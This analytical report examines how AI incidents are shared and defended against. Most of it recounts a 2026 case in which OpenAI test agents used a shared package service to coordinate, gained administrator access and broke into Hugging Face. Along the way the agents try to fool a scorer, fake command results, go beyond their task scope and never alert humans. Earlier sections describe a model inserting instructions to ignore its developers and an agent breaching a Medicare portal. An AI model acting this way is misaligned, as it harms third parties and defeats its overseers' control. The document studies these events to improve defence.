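The most developed channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit set up in 2023 whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), it described a voluntary agreement covering threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability that are specific to the most advanced AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what members may exchange:

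- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks and the poisoning of training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

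Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test models, train them to avoid a known fault or improve monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said in May that this sharing had led to concrete improvements, but gave no figures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had noted in *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) that details of how the companies used the agreement were unclear.

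These categories suit misuse better than misalignment. An agent that on its own breaks into another company's server shows a capability of concern, but nobody has attacked the model. The Forum's membership is also narrow and does not include the developers of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership and to explore sharing with governments.

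The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would have a broader membership. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented a draft on 4 August, written by members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the chip maker NVIDIA. Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would notify anyone affected. Reviewers would examine everything around a failure, including the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people in charge, and then publish advice, tests and detection rules where appropriate. No single vendor would control the findings. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participants would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records.

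Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails does not make the news. He is probably right, since companies can learn from a near miss before anyone is hurt. But a company can hide a near miss more easily than a break-in that a victim has noticed, so a voluntary exchange depends heavily on members' willingness to report their own failures. SAFE was still a draft open for comment when the alliance published it.

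Developers also publish threat reports on people who misuse their models. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 list, *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*, includes seven such reports that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025, on topics such as Iranian influence operations and state-backed hackers. Other defenders can learn what to expect from these reports, but the reports do not always contain data that a detector can use. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 targets. Some security researchers complained that the company had published no addresses or hashes that others could search for.

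Governments have proposed channels of their own. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, saying that lessons from serious failures should not stay within one country or company (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

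### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI promised rules for disclosing its own models' failures only after an embarrassing incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. The company confirmed its role in the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks earlier and said nothing. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not fit neatly into either category.

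On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports of six incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In one, an unreleased model had added instructions to its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Nobody outside the company could have detected this, because the evidence was in its internal records.

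Under the framework, any employee can report a suspected case. Fried and Sabin say OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. Outside organisations may most need a quick warning in these cases, though OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before finishing an investigation. OpenAI's Kai Chen told the reporters that the step was voluntary because the industry had no common disclosure standard.

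A month later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Publishing the incidents lets other developers learn from them, but the delays show that OpenAI's monitoring missed serious misbehaviour as it happened.

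### The Medicare portal

One of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament.

Early on 19 June 2026, the agent was researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI task, without the safeguards that public models usually have. It tried to get non-public data from another Australian health body and failed. It then found a way to run commands on the server behind the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs.

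OpenAI told Services Australia about the break-in on 10 September, 83 days after it happened and about four weeks after OpenAI's own team recorded it. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message until a routine check almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

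Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He dated the break-in to 18 July, a month later than the date in the tabled documents. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information, and later closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

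Collective defence failed at several points here. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian security agencies noticed the break-in when it happened. After OpenAI found out, it took another month to send a warning, which then sat in an inbox. Once the agency had the details, it could confirm the flaw and begin to repair it within days, as it would have done after a tip about a human hacker. But the repair did not change the AI agent's willingness to break in, which only OpenAI could study and correct.

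Mandatory reporting would not necessarily have helped other developers learn from such cases. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another. GovAI recommends that governments extend reporting to near misses and to models that companies use only internally, and require independent investigations of serious cases.

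Open-weight models create a further gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developers of such models have no central log to search after an attack. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them.

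### Why companies hold back

Some obstacles are legal. Competition law discourages rivals from coordinating, so the Frontier Model Forum had to create a legal and technical structure that protects trade secrets and limits how members use shared information. Liability is harder to avoid. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to penalties or lawsuits. The Medicare case shows why they might, since Albanese said the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. If every report can become evidence against the company that made it, lawyers will advise saying as little as possible. But people harmed by an agent also need a way to hold its developer responsible.

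Other obstacles are commercial. A company that reports many incidents may seem more dangerous than a competitor that has looked for none, and its reports may reveal research that helps competitors. The company can remove such details before publishing, but outside readers then cannot tell whether it removed them for safety or for commercial advantage.

Attackers can also learn from a detailed warning, as they might have from the early release of the PHP patch. Likewise, a collection of jailbreaks that helps developers improve their filters also gives attackers inputs to try. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share some tools only through trusted channels because they are too sensitive to publish. Threat intelligence vendors vet their customers so that attackers cannot easily learn what defenders have detected. With such restrictions, smaller defenders may receive only the warnings that are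 safe for everyone to read.

Supporters of collective defence can reply that cybersecurity had most of these problems and reduced them. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share threat indicators under its rules, and from antitrust claims when they exchange them with one another. It also exempts what they give the government from public records requests. These protections made it easier for lawyers to approve sharing, but they are not permanent. Congress let the law lapse on 1 October 2025 and revived it in November, at first only until the end of January 2026.

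The law also covers information about threats to computer systems and their data. A break-in by an AI agent would probably qualify, but a record of a model deceiving its developer might not. AI developers may therefore need separate protection for reports about misalignment.

The SAFE proposal uses aviation as a model. NASA runs a confidential system through which pilots and others can report safety problems, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report because the regulator could otherwise punish them. GovAI similarly recommends that governments require reports of serious AI incidents and test "safe harbor" arrangements for developers that report early and candidly.

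## What did the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face show about collective defence?

Both companies involved in the Hugging Face break-in published detailed accounts of it, and three outside researchers analysed the records the attacking agents left behind. Because these sources cover both the attack and the defence, the incident is a useful test of what a defender with its own AI can do against a large group of AI agents.

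### From a security test to a break-in

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests so that it could measure the models' full ability.

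The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, but they all shared a service called Artifactory that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Staff decided they did not need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down, and staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator access. Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

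OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Late on 8 July, an agent that could not solve its task found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory and asked for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

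Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without using the intended flaws. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they started large joint projects to trick the scorer and searched Hugging Face for information about how it worked.

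On 10 July an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose secrets. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack, about 700 in all. That afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours the group had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

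### How the companies identified the attacker

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged a separate break-in, in which agents had used what they learned in the earlier attacks to get into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials after the break-in on its own systems, and its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI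 accidental attack*, identified this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

This is a good example of threat intelligence. Each company held part of the evidence, and they connected it in less than a day once they compared credentials. But they did so nine days after the first server exposed its secrets, and only because the agents had set off an alarm elsewhere. Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise from its logs by 16 July but included none of them in its notice. If it already had the server name by then, sharing it could have led OpenAI to its own agents up to four days earlier.

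The agents, which had no lawyers, customers or competitors to consider, shared information much faster. They posted stolen production credentials to their board 26 minutes after the first server exposed them, where other agents could use them immediately.

### What AI did for Hugging Face

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion from a combination of several security signals. The company uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in these signals. It then gave AI agents the full log of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

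The analysis also found stolen secrets that a simpler search would have missed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of the longer account that Hugging Face released on 27 July, reports that a basic scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had disguised their traffic. If a company had cancelled only those, the attackers would still have had plenty of working keys.

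AI helped a great deal with understanding the attack, but Hugging Face was slow to detect it. According to noze, several of the company's security systems produced warnings while the attack was under way, but the company did not give them enough priority or connect them in time. The agents obtained secrets from the first server early on a Saturday and had more than two days inside the company's systems before their last recorded action on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

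### The commercial models that refused

Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Noze reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, both made by Anthropic. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials and other attack data from leaving them.

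Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. That seems right, because if a developer relaxed its filters for anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers would make the same claim.

Wijk and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study OpenAI's records. They were working at OpenAI's offices, and the company gave them access to the model without its cyber filters. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access scheme, but Hugging Face had no such arrangement during the emergency. So a defender that depends on a few commercial suppliers can lose its tools when it most needs them, even if the models can do the work.

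An open-weight model avoids this problem for defenders who have the hardware and staff to run it. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do this because its business is hosting AI models. A hospital or a town council would probably need outside help, and might then have to send its logs to someone else.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in a statement published by OpenAI (2026) that AI safety would be solved in the open, with "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The refusals support his case for broad access, though Hugging Face also gains when more people use open models. They are weaker evidence that openness will solve safety, because the attack came from inside a developer's laboratory, and giving other people better AI would not have changed how OpenAI's agents behaved there.

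### Why almost every agent joined

Using AI systems to guard people only works if some of them refuse, object or raise the alarm when others misbehave. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly.

The agents often stated in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and most did not act out of confusion. One acknowledged that it was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

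A few agents had limits on what they would do. One concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The vetoing agent used the same name as the one that had found the exposed credentials and made the first server disclose its secrets, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person even though it had helped break into a company.

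A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some decided that it was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone but did not look for one. Some instead posted their concerns on the message board, where they reached the attackers.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had different tasks and messages, but copies of the same model had the same training, so their decisions should not be counted as hundreds of separate judgements. OpenAI found that during training the research model had sometimes earned rewards after probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that its more serious unauthorised communication with other agents had increased. A defender who added another hundred copies of such a model would gain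 very little extra protection against bad judgement. This case does not show how agents from several developers would have behaved on the same board.

Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the results. When one hesitated, another urged it to keep its promise. This loyalty could be a serious weakness in an AI guard, because a model that has learned to help other agents may help the ones it is supposed to watch.

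The rate of participation may not carry over to commercial products, because OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, removed some of their safeguards and allowed many of them to run for days. In preliminary tests after the incident, the company found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. But companies do run models without those safeguards during testing, which is when the break-in happened.

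### Did the defenders stop the attack?

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was only partly right to say that Hugging Face's staff and agents had "detected and stopped" the activity. At about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before the lockout, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that the researchers' analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day.

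Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but they think an unexpected external process probably killed them, because so many stopped together and none had been discussing a shared deadline. This was unlikely to be a response to the attack, since OpenAI says it found the first evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July. Hugging Face therefore seems to have been lucky that activity on the message board had already fallen a long way by the time it cut off the remaining agents.

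The attack was still dangerous. In noze's summary, Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, 3,892 from 12 July and 1,130 from 13 July. After the coordinators disappeared, the remaining agents collected more credentials, entered the company's private network and downloaded its source code. The lockout stopped them. Some agents mistook the failed connections for a temporary fault and waited for the service to recover, and one told the board that a stolen credential no longer worked.

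Hugging Face stopped the agents it faced on 13 July, but nobody knows whether it could have stopped all 700 with their coordinators still running.

The agents' narrow aim also limited the damage. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages. The agents had gained write access to some of the company's source code, but they were looking for information about a test and had little reason to sabotage anything. An attacker trying to hide malicious code in software that many other companies install could have done far more damage with the same access.

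### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1.2 million entries from the message board and some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). This was too much for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

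GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The researchers write that they cannot rule out that it lied to them or deliberately misled them, and that reading the transcripts may have encouraged it to side with the agents in them. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

The researchers noticed that the model was biased, often adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers checked what they could by hand and still found errors late. The counts of agents that objected or thought of alerting someone come from these AI searches, so they are best read as estimates. Hugging Face avoided this particular conflict of interest by using another developer's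 model, GLM-5.2, though it did not know whose agents it was investigating when it chose that model.

In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked the results of some of their own commands while testing ways to fool the scorer. The researchers found only small, obvious fakes, but they could have missed better ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with what Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, unless the company meant different logs.

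OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the researchers. Fortune (2026) described the assignment as covering only 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from those days. The researchers did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, how well the company's safeguards and response had worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

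OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the researchers say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they note it. Their first large set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI eventually supplied enough to cover more than 90%. METR took no fee. The researchers acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

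### How serious was it?

Cotra and her co-authors describe the incident as extraordinary in scale and complexity. They judge that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. But they note that the agents never found a general method of fooling the scorer, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries may also have made the agents look more impressive than they were.

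Noze argues that the break-in became serious because of ordinary mistakes at Hugging Face, such as a shared account with far too many rights and a network key left where an intruder could find it. Many companies have similar weaknesses, and the remedies are well known. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach objects to the popular story under the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", and wants readers to separate what the models did from what the systems around them permitted.

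Both are partly right. OpenAI told the agents to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks and left them a shared service they could exploit. But nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and many recognised that they were not allowed to, so this was misalignment even if they were only trying to get a passing score. The role of ordinary mistakes is not very reassuring either. Noze quotes Hugging Face's conclusion: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." An old configuration error that human intruders might never have found can do a company great harm when hundreds of agents are looking for a way in.

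### What this means for the argument

The premise that one party's discovery can protect everyone held for software. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found in Artifactory to the maker, JFrog. The patched version lists eight of them (Willison, 2026), and any company that uses Artifactory can install it. Elastic, which sells security software, used Hugging Face's timeline to show its customers which detection rules would pick up each stage of the attack. Nothing comparable was available for the research model. OpenAI stopped using it and locked away its weights, which no other company could have done.

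The case also gives some support to the premise that capable AI is becoming widespread. A published model could reconstruct an attack by agents running mostly on an unreleased one. But reconstructing an attack is easier than stopping one in progress, and to stop this one Hugging Face had to rely on what its monitoring detected. The premise that defenders will have comparable AI and more resources looks weaker. OpenAI's agents had a stronger model, no cyber filters and a great deal of computing power, and Hugging Face was better equipped than most organisations would be.

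The break-in counts most strongly against the assumption that most AI systems will serve their users, at least for copies of closely related models working under pressure. Hugging Face did recover, as the argument for collective defence requires, but the agents were not trying to do lasting harm, so the incident is a poor test of whether damage would be recoverable if they were.

As for concentrated power, OpenAI lost control of its strongest agents, and an outsider discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. That is a reason to want independent defenders, whatever else governments do. But the attack would have been easiest to prevent before it left OpenAI. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On 27 June its staff had the evidence and the power to stop an earlier run, but they let it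 continue. Hugging Face had no right to inspect or end that run. A regulator with that right might have stopped it, if its inspectors had taken the message board more seriously than OpenAI's staff did.

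## In software, does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Hugging Face could have found and fixed beforehand the ordinary weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents get deep into its systems. AI helps both attackers and defenders look for such weaknesses, so its net effect depends on what happens when both search harder. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used a simple mathematical model of this contest and found that extra effort on both sides tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

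### Why the advantage changes sides

In the model, a system contains *N* flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each unit of effort turns up one flaw on average until none remain. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If the attacker spends *A* units of effort and the defender spends *D*, with neither figure above *N*, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

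*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Here *A* is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them.

Suppose the system has 1,000 flaws and both sides always spend the same amount. If each finds 100, the attacker ends up with 90 zero-days, because the two lists hardly overlap. If each finds 500, the attacker has 250, the most possible under equal spending. Beyond that point, more searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer zero-days. If each finds 900, the attacker has 90 again, and if each finds all 1,000, the attacker has none.

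The same formula gives the number of discoveries an attacker needs to expect one zero-day. If the defender knows 100 of the flaws, the attacker needs barely more than one discovery. If the defender knows 900, the attacker needs 10, and if the defender knows 990, the attacker needs 100. Finding the last few flaws therefore helps the defender much more than finding the first few hundred.

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare searching software for flaws to building a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because invaders can go through the gap. But defenders do not always catch up as both sides spend more. A warship can't surround itself with enough interceptor missiles to block every path, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way, so larger missile stocks on both sides probably favour the attacker. Software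 defenders gain in the long run only if they can find nearly all the flaws and if finding a flaw stops attackers from using it.

In the model, better tools have the same effect as bigger budgets, so AI that finds flaws more easily should help attackers until it can find most of them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this change as a move from sparse to dense sampling. It predicts that AI discovery will eventually favour defence, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because patches reach users slowly.

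The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But developers add them constantly, and AI now writes a lot of code. Garfinkel and Dafoe say defenders would have to find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. The total may also include kinds of flaw that nobody was looking for, such as the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

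Another assumption is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Older figures suggest that their discoveries overlapped little before AI tools. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports data from the security researcher Katie Moussouris in which attackers and defenders shared 9% of the flaws they found in young software and 0.8% in mature software. If both sides now use similar AI models, they may find more of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that greater overlap would favour defenders, because they could close more of the flaws attackers know about.

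### Finding flaws without fixing them

A flaw that a defender has found is still open until somebody writes a patch and installs it. The Garfinkel and Dafoe model leaves out this step, but it is easy to add. Take a system with 1,000 flaws again and suppose attackers find 10% of them. Defenders find a share *d* of all the flaws and fix a share *f* of those in time. If the discoveries are independent, attackers hold

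1,000 × 0.1 × (1 − *d* × *f*)

usable flaws.

| Share of flaws that defenders find (*d*) | Share of those that they fix in time (*f*) | Flaws that attackers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 90 |
| 90% | 20% | 82 |
| 90% | 90% | 19 |
| 99% | 99% | about 2 |

If defenders fix only a fifth of the flaws they find, raising the share they find from 50% to 90% takes just eight flaws away from attackers. Even finding all 1,000 would leave attackers with 80. If defenders still found only half but fixed everything they found, attackers would have 50.

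Overlap between the flaws the two sides find makes little difference to this. Even if defenders found every flaw that attackers found, attackers would still have 80 of their 100 flaws when *f* is 20%, and 10 when *f* is 90%.

The last row of the table is not safe either. With an average of two usable flaws, there is roughly an 86% chance that attackers have at least one. To cut that chance to 5%, defenders would have to find and fix about 99.95% of all flaws. Attackers may need several flaws in a row to get past layered defences, but even near-perfect work by defenders can leave a determined attacker with a way in.

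### AISI's network tests

Some of the clearest evidence of what attackers could do comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models on simulated company networks (cyber ranges). One range, The Last Ones, has weak defences and a 32-step attack route that AISI planted for models to find. AISI reported that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

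AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security and no planted route. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the task, in which each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no password for it, and had to gain control of the research division's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, never succeeded, though AISI noted that it might have with more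 time or different instructions.

AISI said the Astra models went beyond known techniques. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

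Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. A badly configured router let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines at its edge. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

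The result therefore shows what these models can do once they have some access to a network that nobody is watching. Many real networks may be almost as unwatched. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which specialists from the American cybersecurity agency attacked two operators of critical infrastructure, with the operators' knowledge. The specialists gained control of central systems at both, and only one operator's security team detected and contained the first intrusion. A security team can make a large difference, but a company cannot assume that having one is enough.

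According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI also regards its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software around the models or a larger budget could improve it. But harder targets still stop them. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

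A low price doesn't by itself favour attackers, because any network owner could pay the same $168 to have GPT-6.2 Astra look for ways in, if OpenAI allowed it. But the owner then has to close whatever the model finds, while an attacker only has to use it. Such low prices also make it harder to deter attackers by raising the cost of attacks, at least on networks without active defenders.

### Why attackers can automate more

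The security technologist Bruce Schneier, with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, had expected something like this in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). They argued that AI agents were learning to link the stages of an attack and run them at computer speed and scale, which would help attackers first. In the longer run, they thought, defenders could use the same abilities to find and repair flaws continuously.

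Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has explained why defenders may find this harder. He argues, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), that attackers get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or does not. AI agents do well at tasks with such signals, since they can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. A defender often cannot tell whether an action has helped. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect.

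For this reason, Chismon thinks a person still has to assess each defensive action and take responsibility for it. In the worked example, this mostly limits *f*. AI can search a copy of the software for flaws continuously, but someone must approve installing the fix on a hospital's live system. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence. The NCSC is also building AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks. He acknowledges that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive actions safe enough to rely on.

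### What AI has done for defenders

Defenders have become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Large software makers have also turned many discoveries into patches. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the number (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, patched more than a thousand in a single month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

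These figures show that a well-funded software maker can now write far more patches than before. They don't show how many customers installed the patches, and customers who have to test each update before using it now have far more to test.

Formal verification could spare defenders some of this work by ruling out whole kinds of flaw. In the worked example, if proofs removed half of the 1,000 flaws, every number in the last column of the table would also halve, even if defenders became no better at finding and fixing the rest.

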